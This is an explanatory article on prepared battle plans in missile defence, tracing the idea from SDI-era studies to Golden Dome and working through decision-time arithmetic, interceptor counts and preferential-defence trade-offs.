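# Prepared battle plans in missile defence: what operators select and what software decides

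## How missile defence works and where the idea of a prepared plan comes from

Missile defence is the effort to destroy attacking missiles, or the warheads they carry, before they reach their targets. It needs sensors to find the missiles, interceptors (missiles or other vehicles) to destroy them or their warheads, and battle management, which is the work of tracking the missiles and warheads, assigning weapons to them, ordering fire and judging the results. Against a long-range missile, some of that work may have to happen within a minute or so of launch, too fast for anyone to direct individual shots.

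Officers and engineers can write several battle plans before an attack. Each plan is a set of rules for which targets to engage, with which weapons, in what order and under what conditions. When warning comes, operators select a plan and set its parameters, such as a threshold for firing or a list of places to defend, and computers carry it out. American planners considered this approach in the 1980s for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. It is relevant again because the United States is now trying to build Golden Dome, a national missile defence that may include weapons in orbit.

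### The flight of a ballistic missile

A ballistic missile burns its rocket motors during the boost phase at the start of its flight, then coasts the rest of the way. The boost phase lasts only several minutes, according to *Summer Study 1985* (1985) by the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the SDI programme on computing. The missile then releases a "bus", a small manoeuvring vehicle carrying about ten warheads, which sends each warhead on a slightly different path and may scatter decoys among them. Engineers often count this as a separate post-boost phase. The midcourse phase is the unpowered flight through space, which takes 20 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile. A missile launched from a submarine may have almost no midcourse phase. The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and may last as little as 40 seconds.

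Defenders would like to hit a missile during its boost phase. Its exhaust emits a great deal of energy with a distinctive signature, which makes it easy to find. The missile is also a large and rather fragile target, whereas a warhead has to be tough enough to survive re-entry. Most importantly, all the warheads and decoys are still on board. In *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), the Department of Defense estimated that a future booster might deploy tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so destroying each booster would give the defence an advantage of perhaps 100 to 1. Once the decoys are released, the defence has to tell them from warheads in space, and light decoys are hard to distinguish until the atmosphere slows them down.

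An interceptor on American soil is much too far from a launch site deep inside Russia or China to reach a missile during its boost phase. A boost-phase weapon therefore has to sit near the launch site or pass overhead in orbit. The Eastport Study Group wanted coverage of the whole globe and concluded that the weapons must be in orbit.

A defence based in orbit needs many weapons, though, because satellites keep moving and most of them are out of range at any given moment. The group assumed that a weapon could reach about 2,000 km, which lets one platform cover about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If every missile rises from the same spot, only that share of the orbiting force can engage during the boost phase, so roughly forty weapons must be in orbit for each one in range. If the launches are spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 km, the usable share rises to about 10 percent.

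The Department of Defense argued for a separate layer of defence for each part of the flight, rather than relying on the boost phase alone. Three layers that each let through 10 percent of the attack would together let through 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001), probably for less money than a single layer that stops 99.9 percent. But this calculation holds only if each layer's performance doesn't depend on how well the earlier layers did. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for the US Congress, noted that poor results early in the battle could overload the later layers. By its rough estimate, a defence with 4,100 interceptors in orbit by 1998 could at best destroy 2,500 of 10,000 Soviet warheads in the boost and post-boost phases, which is 25 percent rather than 90.

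### What battle management involves

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also set out the tasks of battle management, and drew heavily on a framework that Albert W. Small and P. Kathleen Groveston had written at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, in July 1985. The tasks are the same in every phase, although the sensors and weapons differ. OTA's hypothetical example for the boost phase runs roughly like this:

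1. Detect: infrared telescopes on a satellite pick up the hot exhaust of rising missiles.
2. Track: sensors record the path of each missile, and computers match the data from different satellites so that one missile keeps one identification number.
3. Assess: the system works out how many missiles have risen, from where and of what type, and which of its own weapons can reach them.
4. Decide: a higher authority permits firing, or the system relies on permission that the authority gave in advance. Computers settle which missiles to attack first.
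5. Assign: a computer matches weapons to targets. In the example, interceptors 7888 and 7930 go to booster 754.
6. Fire: the interceptor receives its target data, passes a quick check, launches, and takes course corrections on the way.
7. Judge the result: computers strike destroyed missiles off the target list. Survivors remain on it.

Tracking is hard because the defence has to aim at where the target will be when the interceptor arrives. In an example from OTA, an interceptor that travels at 8 km per second starts 2,000 km from the meeting point. It needs 250 seconds to get there, and in that time a warhead in space moves 1,750 km. A coasting warhead is predictable because only gravity acts on it, but a missile that is still accelerating and dropping its stages is much less so. A missile in the boost phase is therefore one of the hardest targets to aim ahead of, although it is the easiest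 to see.

Most of these steps are clearly work for computers. The debate is about where a person fits in, and it has two standard terms. A system with a human *in the loop* fires only after a person approves, while a system with a human *on the loop* fires by itself as a person watches and can stop it.

OTA's analysis suggests that keeping an operator in the loop would be impractical if it meant approving every shot. The defence might have to release hundreds or thousands of space-based interceptors within minutes, and no operator could authorise them one at a time. OTA expected that an operator supervising from on the loop would probably notice only a gross malfunction, such as interceptors heading in obviously wrong directions or failing to fire at all. A prepared plan does not fit neatly into either category, because the operator selects it before the first shot and approves a way of fighting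 without knowing the individual targets.

### From Reagan's speech to the 1988 report

On March 23, 1983, Reagan asked American scientists for the means to make ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete". He then ordered a technical study, and more than 50 scientists and engineers worked on it under James C. Fletcher, a former head of NASA. A panel chaired by Brockway McMillan studied battle management, and its findings became Volume V of the Fletcher study in October 1983.

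The Department of Defense published a summary of the whole study the following April. It described a defence in which each layer would be partly autonomous, with its own computers, sensors, weapons and rules of engagement. It also warned that the software, on the order of 10 million lines of code, would be harder to develop than the hardware. It said little about the role of people, but noted that in each phase "there are options available to the commander depending on the nature of ..." This hints at prepared plans, but an option could equally be something a commander thinks up on the spot.

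The programme's managers soon appointed the Eastport Study Group, led by the computer scientist Danny Cohen, to give a second opinion on the computing. The group met for 17 days in the summer of 1985. It admired Volume V as an early study but criticised the contractors who came after it for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating battle management as an extra worth less than five percent of the cost. The group called battle management the paramount problem of strategic defence and preferred a design whose parts depended less on one another.

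The group also held that human intervention is necessary to control strategic forces, but that a purely defensive force might not need as much control as an offensive one. Its reasoning was presumably that an interceptor launched by mistake would do less harm than a nuclear missile, which seems right. The group added that none of the proposed space-based weapons could cause damage on the ground. A mistaken launch could still do harm, for instance if the interceptors destroyed another country's peaceful rocket.

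Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether the scheme was feasible, including its software. OTA delivered a classified report in August 1987 and an unclassified one in May 1988, after a long argument with the Pentagon over what it could print. OTA identified four points at which a person might intervene. People could move the system from peacetime to alert status, release the weapons, or switch the computers to a back-up algorithm if the first one was failing. They could also make a "selection from a pre-specified set of tactics for terminal phase", based on how the earlier phases had gone.

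That last item is the clearest early statement that operators would choose among plans prepared beforehand. OTA's staff, under project director Thomas H. Karas, published the idea but did not claim to have invented it. They presented all four points as features that designers were already considering, so who had the idea first remains unclear.

In OTA's version, the commander would have watched 20 to 30 minutes of battle before choosing from the tactics that an automated battle manager presented. Once the terminal phase began, the commander probably could not change that choice. OTA expected the boost phase to be closer to fully automated. Once a person had allowed the highest level of alert, the system would respond to threats by itself unless its designers built in a separate step for weapons release. Selecting a plan at the first warning of a launch is the same kind of decision but harder,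 because there are perhaps tens of seconds to make it and much less information.

### Golden Dome

The United States never deployed the layered shield that these panels studied. Its defence against long-range missiles is much smaller. Kari Bingen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, described it in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026) as 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, which the country put in place as North Korea and Iran developed longer-range missiles.

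In an executive order of January 2025, President Donald Trump called for a far broader design to defend the country against all forms of missile attack, whether by major powers or rogue states, which led to Golden Dome. Bingen's colleague Tom Karako stressed at the same event that Golden Dome is an initiative rather than a single system, meant first to connect what the military already has and then to develop new weapons. A new headquarters, JTF-Gold, is to oversee it day to day for the commander of US Northern Command.

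The plan is initially narrower than the order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, set out two stages in September 2026, which El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* calls Epic 1 and Epic 2. Epic 1, due by 2028, would use mostly existing equipment to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. Epic 2, due by 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

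Estimates of the cost are hard to compare. Guetlein has put it at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty for a system that fully carries out the order. Guetlein says outside estimators do not understand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the Budget Office on it, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

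Of Golden Dome's parts, the space-based interceptor most directly revives the old SDI problem. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes these interceptors as satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while they are still boosting. The system could need thousands of them (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026), because only a small share of those in orbit can reach any one launch site at any moment.

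No such constellation exists yet. The Space Force is running a prize competition among 12 companies, with up to $3.2 billion at stake and flight tests due to begin in 2027. Guetlein announced in August 2026 that 12 contractors had passed the first of four milestones. But on November 30, Bloomberg News reported that officials had dropped several firms for weak results at that milestone, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX, Turion Space and a unit of General Dynamics lost their places in the group developing software to control the armed satellites.

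If the missile defence software runs on prepared plans, people will write the plans beforehand and choose among them when a warning comes, and the software will make the remaining decisions.

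## How many seconds remain for a human decision

How long operators have to choose a plan comes down to a subtraction. The decision window is the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which firing still achieves its purpose. For a missile in its boost phase, it works out as

W = B − D − C − F

where

- B is the burn time of the missile, from launch until its motors go out
- D is the time the sensors need to detect the missile and track it well enough to aim
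- C is the delay in processing and sending data and orders
- F is the fly-out time, which the interceptor needs to reach the missile.

If W is negative, the interceptor arrives too late even when the software fires by itself as soon as it has a track.

The attacker sets B by choosing the missile. The defender can reduce D and C with better sensors and faster computers, but only up to a point. F depends on the interceptor's speed and the distance it has to fly. The defender can shorten that distance by paying for more interceptors in orbit, so that the nearest one is closer, which gives operators more time to decide.

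### The SDI timeline

In January 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit* reported that SDI planners wanted to launch interceptors about 58 seconds after Soviet missiles began to rise. The sensors would take about 30 seconds to register the attack, which left the commander 28 seconds to switch the defence on.

An interceptor could leave much later than that and still catch some missiles. The Christian Science Monitor gave the boost phase as five minutes at most and the fly-out time as two minutes or more. An interceptor two minutes away could therefore leave up to 180 seconds after the launch and still arrive by the end of a five-minute boost. If we ignore communication delay, the formula gives a window of 300 − 30 − 120 = 150 seconds, more than five times the 28 seconds in the timeline.

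But few interceptors would be within two minutes' flight of their targets. An interceptor flying at 8 km per second, the speed in OTA's example, can cover about 1,940 km if it leaves at 58 seconds but only 960 km if it leaves at 180. The area within reach grows with the square of the distance, so only about a quarter as many interceptors could take part at 180 seconds as at 58. In a mass attack, the missiles would then outnumber the interceptors in range by a wider margin, and more missiles would get through.

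The planners probably chose 58 seconds because it was the last moment at which they could still use the full range of their interceptors. At 8 km per second, an interceptor needs 250 seconds to cross the 2,000 km that the Eastport Study Group took as a weapon's useful range. Adding the 58 seconds gives 308 seconds, almost exactly the length of the boost phase, though the match may be a coincidence.

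James Abrahamson, the general who ran the SDI programme, was less strict. He pledged that a person would make the final decision, and he judged that boost-phase performance would hardly suffer if that decision came between 40 and 100 seconds after launch. A warning 30 seconds after launch would leave the commander 10 to 70 seconds to decide.

The upper end looks generous, because by the same arithmetic as before, waiting until 100 seconds instead of 58 shrinks the area within reach by about a third. Abrahamson may also have been counting on hits in the post-boost phase, while the bus was still releasing warheads. The physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller did so in 1990, when they assumed about 600 seconds from the launch of a Soviet SS-18 missile to the end of its warhead release. If an interceptor can arrive that late and still be useful, the same delay shrinks the area by only about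 15 percent. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) has since calculated, from data on a Russian space rocket that uses the SS-18's first two stages, that the missile burns for only 245 to 264 seconds. An interceptor that hit the bus at 595 seconds would stop only one of its ten warheads, because the other nine would already have been released.

Others in the 1980s gave different limits. *Fast Track For C3I* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984) quoted Donald Latham, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that a boost-phase defence had to be active within two to three minutes of launch. This is close to the physical limit of 180 seconds. The private group High Frontier, which had proposed a similar shield in 1982, wanted to fire the interceptors before the Soviet missiles left the ground. The 28 seconds is therefore best read as the time a commander had if the defence was to work at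 full strength. A later decision would still have saved some cities, but fewer.

### What thirty seconds of thought costs

Five minutes is a long burn by current standards. American and Russian solid-fuel missiles burn out in about three minutes, and analysts believe that China's do too (Wright, 2026, *Space-based Missile Defense*). North Korea's older liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for four to five minutes, but its newer solid-fuel Hwasong-18 seems to burn for less than three.

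Take a missile that burns for 180 seconds, sensors that need 45 seconds to produce a usable track, and an interceptor that flies at 6 km per second. If the operators spend t seconds deliberating, the interceptor can reach

R = 6 × (180 − 45 − t) km.

The reach is 6 × 135 = 810 km with no deliberation and 6 × 105 = 630 km with 30 seconds of it. Each satellite covers a circle on the map, so the shorter reach cuts the area it covers to about 60 percent ((630 ÷ 810)² ≈ 0.605). The defender needs about 65 percent more satellites to make up for this (1 ÷ 0.605 ≈ 1.65).

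The example is crude, and its simplifications mostly understate the effect of delay. It ignores communication delay and assumes that the interceptor starts at full speed and can hit the missile in the last second of the burn. OTA thought that 5 to 10 seconds might pass between an observation and the order to fire. If we subtract 10 seconds for this, the interceptor's reach after a 30-second decision drops to 570 km. Separately, if the last useful hit comes 20 seconds before burnout, because by then the missile is already fast enough to reach part of the United States, a 30-second decision requires 83 percent more satellites rather than 65 percent more.

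However, the example assumes that all the missiles rise from a single point, which exaggerates the effect of a delay. If the launch sites are far apart, more of the satellites are within range of at least one missile, so a delay matters less.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) uses a similar calculation to estimate the size of a constellation, and it too leaves out the interceptor's acceleration. It combines detection, communication and deliberation into a single "release time", for which it tries 45, 30 and 15 seconds. The shortest would need a breakthrough in sensors and a highly automated command system, and would leave "functionally no decision time". FPRI's modelling suggests that the Congressional Budget Office used about 15 seconds in a recent report on space-based interceptors, which would mean that its estimate is for a system with effectively no time for a human decision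 after a launch.

### The American Physical Society's figures

The American Physical Society (APS) has studied boost-phase defence in much more detail. It released its first study in 2003, and a journal published it the following year as *Boost-Phase Intercept Systems for National Missile Defense* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004). *Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* assumes that solid-fuel missiles burn for about three minutes and liquid-fuel ones for about four. Clouds can hide a rising missile until it reaches an altitude of about 7 km, which takes roughly 30 seconds for a solid-fuel missile and 45 for a liquid-fuel one. The defence then needs another 15 seconds for a solid-fuel missile, or 20 for a liquid-fuel one, to work out where it is heading. So the defence can sensibly fire no earlier than 45 seconds after the launch of a solid-fuel missile, or 65 seconds after the launch of a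 liquid-fuel one.

Barton and colleagues then asked how much longer the defence could wait if it fired from land or sea. Against a liquid-fuel missile from North Korea, interceptors in Russia or the Sea of Japan would have about 40 seconds to spare if they flew at 6.5 km per second. Against a solid-fuel missile, they would have 30 to 40 seconds, but only if they flew at about 10 km per second, which is faster than an intercontinental missile. Nobody had built such an interceptor. Iran is a larger country, so the margins there are shorter. Interceptors of that speed in the Persian Gulf would have about 15 seconds to spare against liquid-fuel missiles. Against solid-fuel missiles the margin would be less than 10 seconds, even with interceptors both in the Caspian Sea and in Turkmenistan or Afghanistan.

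A person would not get all of these seconds, because the APS counts everything after the first estimate of the missile's path as "decision time". That includes checking whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other rocket or a deliberate fake, and clearing up doubts about the state of the defence itself. The first study also counted communication delays. A commander who hears that the system allows 30 seconds of decision time might have only 10 or 15 seconds to decide.

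The commander would also have no time to correct a mistake. Barton and colleagues found that after an interceptor launches, fewer than 170 seconds remain against a liquid-fuel missile and fewer than 120 against a solid-fuel one. That is too little time to see whether the shot worked and fire again, so the defence would have to launch at once all the interceptors it wanted to use.

The second study, the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), kept the firing times of 45 and 65 seconds and applied them to actual North Korean missiles. It gives the Hwasong-15 a burn time of 289 seconds and the Hwasong-18 about 170. It also contains the clearest estimate of what decision time costs in orbit:

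| Attack from North Korea | Interceptors needed with no decision time | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

A 30-second delay increases the size of the constellation by 25 to 38 percent against the liquid-fuel missile and more than doubles it against the solid-fuel missile. The latter increase is well above the 65 percent in the simple example because the interceptors in the study have less useful flying time, so a conventional half-minute delay takes away a larger share of it. At an average acceleration of 10 g, they take about 40 seconds to reach their full speed of 4 km per second, and they have to hit the Hwasong-18 no later than 165 seconds after its launch.

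These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if every interceptor works, the attacker uses no countermeasures and the defence does not try to protect Alaska and the northern edge of the other states. In an April 2026 talk, *The "Golden Dome"*, Frederick Lamb gave slightly higher figures for a system with 30 seconds to assess the situation: 4,000 interceptors against one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 against ten. Lamb chaired the 2025 study, so his figures are an update rather than independent confirmation.

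The American Physical Society also estimated that the 5,500-interceptor constellation would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to deploy. The half minute for a decision accounts for 1,500 of the interceptors, or roughly $27 billion to $49 billion. Cheaper rockets and mass production might cut these costs by a factor of ten, as SpaceX has done for launch costs, but a weapon that must work the first time may not allow the same savings.

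For Golden Dome, General Guetlein has made affordability one of the criteria for going into production. He will decide on space-based interceptors only after the competing companies have passed all four stages of trials, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. A design that fires almost automatically needs fewer satellites, so it will look more affordable than one that waits for a person to decide.

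### Missiles that leave no time at all

An attacker can leave no time for a human decision. Suppose the missile burns for 120 seconds, detection and tracking take 45 seconds, and the nearest interceptor is 100 seconds away. That leaves 120 − 45 − 100 = −25 seconds. The interceptor would have to launch 25 seconds before anyone knew where to send it, so automating the decision wouldn't help.

More satellites could help in principle. An interceptor that flies at 6 km per second has 75 seconds to reach this missile, and so could hit it from up to 450 km away. A circle of that radius has less than a third of the area of the 810 km circle, so the defender would need more than three times as many satellites as before, even with no time allowed for a human decision. Barton and colleagues, using more realistic assumptions, concluded that no interceptor rocket could in practice reach a missile that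 burns for two minutes or less.

Missiles with short burn times are feasible. Barton and colleagues thought a burn of 130 seconds was certainly possible. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build a missile that burned for 100 seconds if it accepted a lighter payload. Wright cites Defense Department studies in which the burn lasts less than a minute. With 45 seconds for detection and tracking, a 60-second burn would leave the interceptor 15 seconds to fly, enough to travel 90 km.

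Waiting to attack until just after burnout would help the defence little against a modern missile. Wright notes that some missiles release their first objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout, and that engineers know how to release warheads while the last stage is still burning. After burnout, the warheads also have enough speed to reach the United States, even if a hit on the bus throws them off target.

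### Other phases and other weapons

The midcourse phase leaves much more time for a decision. Barton and colleagues put the time available to observe and intercept a warhead in this phase at 20 to 25 minutes. Subtracting 250 seconds for the interceptor's flight from the lower figure leaves nearly 16 minutes for tracking and deciding. Telling warheads from decoys would take much of that time, but a commander could still ask questions, compare plans and change a decision. Submarine-launched missiles are the exception because their midcourse phase is very short.

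The terminal phase lasts less than a minute, which is shorter than the boost phase, but by then the defence has had up to half an hour's notice of an intercontinental missile. The commander can therefore choose the tactics before the phase begins, as OTA suggested. A defence against short-range missiles gets no such notice because the whole flight is short. The US Navy's Aegis system, for instance, has to react to some threats within 15 seconds.

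Lasers would leave more time for a decision by removing nearly all of the fly-out time. OTA calculated that a laser beam could reach a target 2,000 km away 13 milliseconds after the last sensor reading. For the missile with a 180-second burn, tracking would take 45 seconds and processing 10, leaving 125 seconds for both the decision and the time the beam must stay on the missile to damage it. In a mass attack, each laser would also have to hit several missiles in turn, so waiting would still let some through.

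Lasers have limited range. The Airborne Laser, which the United States was developing when Barton and colleagues wrote, would have reached about 600 km against liquid-fuel missiles and 300 km against solid-fuel ones, which withstand heat better. Golden Dome is not due to get directed-energy weapons until its second stage in 2035. Any space-based interceptors it fields before then will still need the full fly-out time to reach their targets.

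### Deciding before the launch

In 1988, however, Pentagon officials told The Christian Science Monitor that a commander would be very unlikely to have only a few seconds to react to a complete surprise. They said that in most crises there would be signs for days or weeks, such as rising tension or movements of conventional forces, and people could make many of the decisions then. Guetlein similarly said in September 2026 that control of Golden Dome can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*).

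OTA noted that people can raise the alert status over minutes or hours, and that in a crisis they could also review the plans and choose which places to defend. They could also clear peaceful rockets in advance. Barton and colleagues found that the defence often could not tell a space launch from an attack, and would have to shoot at every rocket that nobody had cleared before it took off.

But a commander who knows that the week has been tense still doesn't know whether the rocket that has just appeared is part of an attack. Latham said in 1984 that the United States had to assess about 500 missile launches a year. The Soviet Union had recently fired a large number of long-range missiles in a very short time, presumably as an exercise. Even a commander who had settled everything else beforehand would have had to decide within the 28 seconds whether a launch was part of an attack.

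The reply is also weakest for some of the attacks that a limited defence is supposed to stop. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) write that supporters of such a defence have in mind cases including accidental launches, unauthorised launches and small strikes meant to coerce the United States. An accidental launch can happen when there is no crisis. The "decapitation" strike that Golden Dome's first stage is meant to deter depends on surprise, so the attacker would want to avoid a visible build-up.

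Small attacks leave more time for a decision. On the American Physical Society's figures, stopping ten solid-fuel missiles with no decision time takes a constellation of 16,000 interceptors, while stopping one after a 30-second pause takes 3,600. The larger constellation could therefore wait 30 seconds and still stop as many as four missiles, if they came from a region it covers. A typical accidental launch would be a single missile, but Lamb and Grego put a limited coercive strike at a dozen and an unauthorised attack by a Russian submarine at 16. If the operators want the software to wait for them when one missile rises but to fire at once when a dozen do, somebody has to write that rule into the plan beforehand.

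## What a prepared battle plan contains and how the software carries it out

OTA gave a hypothetical example of such a rule in 1988. If three intercontinental missiles rise within a minute, the system arms itself, and if the sensors then detect a fourth, the computers launch space-based interceptors. SDI never produced an operational plan, so examples like this and the design studies of the period are the best guide to what one would contain.

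### The parts of a plan

A plan would need at least six kinds of rule. The examples in the table do not come from a real plan.

| Part of the plan | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rule | The sensor evidence on which the software may fire | Three launches within a minute, then a fourth |
| Target priorities | Which missiles or warheads to attack first | Missiles that carry the most warheads |
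| Places to defend | How much each city, base or command post counts | Command posts before airfields |
| Interceptors per target | How many to fire, and whether to fire them all at once | Two at each warhead |
| Reserves | How many interceptors to hold back | A fifth of the stock for later phases |
| Conditions for changing tactics | When the software should switch to other rules | Fire one at a time once there is time to check the result |

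Engineers were working out firing rules in advance long before SDI. According to *A Suite of Weapon Assignment Algorithms for a SDI Mid-Course Battle Manager* (Metler, Preston and Hofmann, 1990), the "Prim-Read" plans of the late 1950s set out where to put interceptors and how to fire them when the number of attacking missiles was unknown. In a later version of the problem, people set a limit on the value that any one attacking weapon may destroy, and an algorithm finds the fewest interceptors needed to stay within that limit. Metler and colleagues worked on a different problem, how to use the interceptors once the attack is under way and the sensors can see it.

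The trigger rule in OTA's example has two launch counts and a time limit, but it also depends on what the software counts as a launch. In a simplified algorithm that OTA described elsewhere in its study, a satellite sweeps its sensor across the Soviet Union region by region and records every source of radiation strong enough to be a rocket. A source counts as a launch if it appears in the same region in three sweeps in a row. With a lower radiation threshold or only two sweeps, the software would react sooner but be more likely to mistake something else for a missile.

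Waiting for more launches also takes time. Suppose that four missiles rise 10 seconds apart, each burns for 180 seconds, and the sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track each one. The fourth missile meets the rule 75 seconds after the first one rose, which leaves 105 seconds to reach the first missile before it burns out. If the software had fired at its first track, it would have had 135 seconds. The rule therefore delays the shot at the first missile as much as half a minute of human thought would, and reduces the distance a 6 km-per-second interceptor can cover in time from 810 km to 630 km.

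OTA's examples of target priorities mostly rely on geometry. In the boost phase, the software picks the missile or bus that will come closest to the reach of a particular weapons satellite. In the midcourse phase, it picks the warheads that interceptors from a given base can reach soonest, and in the terminal phase, the warheads nearest to their targets. These rules are easy to compute, and they avoid missing shots that are about to become impossible. But they don't distinguish a missile with ten warheads from one with a single warhead. A plan can add that distinction, and OTA allowed the missile's type and launch site to affect the order of attack.

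A battle plan needs a rule for reserves because the same interceptors may have several uses. An orbiting interceptor can attack a missile, a bus or, in the more advanced designs, a warhead in space. It may also have to protect its own satellite from anti-satellite weapons. When OTA estimated how many warheads would get through, it assumed that a substantial percentage of the orbiting interceptors would be used for self-defence or would not work. The software that Metler and colleagues described has separate limits for the total number of shots, the shots in each period and the shots from each group of weapons. An officer who wants to keep interceptors back for a second wave can set the limit on total shots below the number of interceptors in stock.

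Changing a battle plan during the battle depends on equipment as much as on rules. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute contrasts a fixed plan, worked out completely beforehand, with one that a commander can change as the battle proceeds. To change the plan, the commander needs sensors that observe results immediately, a centre that can assess those results and has the authority to change the plan, links from the sensors to the centre and from the centre to the weapons, and weapons that can respond quickly. A boost-phase battle lasts only a few minutes, so there may be no time for reports to reach a person and for orders to come back. In that case, the plan must either specify in advance which reports should lead to which changes or stay fixed.

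### One engagement in the boost phase

OTA's table of battle management functions lists the steps from detecting a missile to judging the result and shows where the plan applies.

During detection and tracking, the system separates the moving missile from clouds and the stationary background. The plan matters little at this stage, apart from its thresholds for what counts as a missile.

When the system assesses the attack, it works out which weapons satellites are in range now and which will be in range when the buses separate from their missiles. It does both because an interceptor that arrives too late to hit a missile may still hit its bus.

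The next step is permission to fire. Under the trigger rule, this permission is given in advance. If the commander sends no order because the attack is too fast or the link has failed, the fourth launch is enough to permit firing.

Computers then "determine strategy and battle plan". The battle plan in the table is the order in which to attack the missiles, which software works out after the attack begins from the missiles' paths, the satellites' positions, the likely impact points and the time at which each bus will separate. The plan prepared beforehand supplies the rules for working out this order, such as how to weigh a missile that is easy to reach against one that threatens a command post.

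The software then picks a missile, assigns two interceptors to it, and commands their satellites to check that the interceptors work. OTA did not describe what happens if an interceptor fails the check, but presumably the software would assign another.

If the first interceptors miss a missile, its bus separates and becomes a new target. But OTA noted that interceptors meant for the buses would have to launch during the boost phase, perhaps before the buses had separated. The software therefore has to decide how many to launch at the buses before it has data on how many missiles the first shots stopped. It can base that number only on a rule in the plan or on an estimate of how often its interceptors hit.

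### How many interceptors to fire at each target

Let p be the probability that one interceptor destroys its target. If the defence fires n interceptors at a warhead and each succeeds or fails independently, the probability that the warhead gets through is

(1 − p)^n.

If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying the warhead (p = 0.8), the chance that the warhead gets through is 20 percent with one shot, 4 percent with two (0.2 × 0.2) and 0.8 percent with three. Each extra interceptor costs the same but reduces that chance by less than the one before.

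The defence can save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing a second only if the first missed. The warhead still gets through only if both shots miss, which again has a 4 percent chance. The defence needs the second interceptor only 20 percent of the time, so it uses 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 interceptors per warhead on average rather than 2. Against 100 warheads, that is about 120 interceptors instead of 200.

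However, waiting to judge the first shot before firing a second takes more time. If an interceptor in the midcourse phase needs 250 seconds to reach its target, two shots in turn take more than eight minutes, plus the time to judge the first result. That can fit into a midcourse phase of 20 minutes or more if the sensors find the warheads early enough. The boost phase is too short for this, so the defence has to fire all the interceptors it wants to use at once.

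The defence also needs a reliable way to tell whether an interceptor has hit its target. If the sensors report one miss in ten as a hit, the software will not fire again at those warheads. The share of warheads that gets through then rises from 4 percent to 5.6 percent, because 2 percent survive an undetected miss and 3.6 percent survive two shots.

The average of 1.2 interceptors per warhead is also not enough to set the size of the reserve, because the number of misses varies by chance. If the defence fires a first round of 100 interceptors at 100 warheads, it should expect 20 misses. A reserve of 20 would run short about 44 percent of the time and a reserve of 28 about 2 percent, so the officer who sets this parameter is choosing how much risk of running short to accept.

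The formula's most doubtful assumption is that shots fail independently. If every interceptor fired at a warhead would home in on the same decoy, firing more of them would not help. If this happens with one warhead in ten, and a single shot works 80 percent of the time overall, two shots at each warhead let through about 11 percent of them rather than the 4 percent the formula predicts. No number of extra shots could bring this below 10 percent. A plan can reduce the problem by using different kinds of interceptor on the same target, if the defence has them.

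### Which places to defend

When there are too few interceptors for all the warheads, it can be better to defend some places fully and leave the others undefended. This is called preferential defence.

Suppose 100 warheads are heading for 50 targets, two for each, and one warhead is enough to destroy a target. The defence has 60 interceptors, each with a hit probability of p = 0.8. If the software spreads the interceptors at random, with no more than one per warhead, the chance that it assigns interceptors to both warheads aimed at a given target is 60/100 × 59/99, or about 36 percent. Both interceptors must then hit, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The target's chance of surviving is therefore about 23 percent, so the defence saves about 11 of the 50 targets.

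If the defence instead picks 30 targets and fires one interceptor at each of the 60 warheads heading for them, each of those targets has a 64 percent chance of surviving, so the defence saves about 19. The 20 undefended targets are certain to be lost.

| Use of the 60 interceptors | Targets defended | Targets saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| One each at 60 warheads picked at random | No particular ones | 11 |
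| One at each warhead heading for the chosen targets | 30 | 19 |
| Two at once at each warhead heading for the chosen targets | 15 | 14 |
| One, then a second if the first misses | About 25 | About 23 |

The best result requires time for a second shot. Without that time, defending 30 targets saves the most, but each has only a 64 percent chance of surviving. Defending 15 saves fewer, but each of those has a 92 percent chance. An officer might accept the lower total to protect a command post the country can't do without. On these figures, adding two interceptors to a defended target is worth more than using them to defend another target only if the first target is at least 2.3 times as important.

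Somebody has to choose the 30 before the attack, as mathematics cannot determine which ones to pick. The places that Metler and colleagues listed include population centres, missile silos, airfields and communications sites. The defence gives each place a numerical value, which puts cities and missile silos on the same scale. Whoever sets these values is implicitly deciding how many people a silo is worth.

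The SDI programme wanted a version in which the software makes the final choice during the battle. OTA explained this "adaptive preferential defense" with an example of 2,000 warheads attacking 1,000 targets. Half the targets face one warhead each, and the other half face three each. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. Spreading them at random would save about 312 targets. If the defence first covers the 500 targets that face a single warhead, then uses the remaining interceptors to cover another 166 completely, it saves 666.

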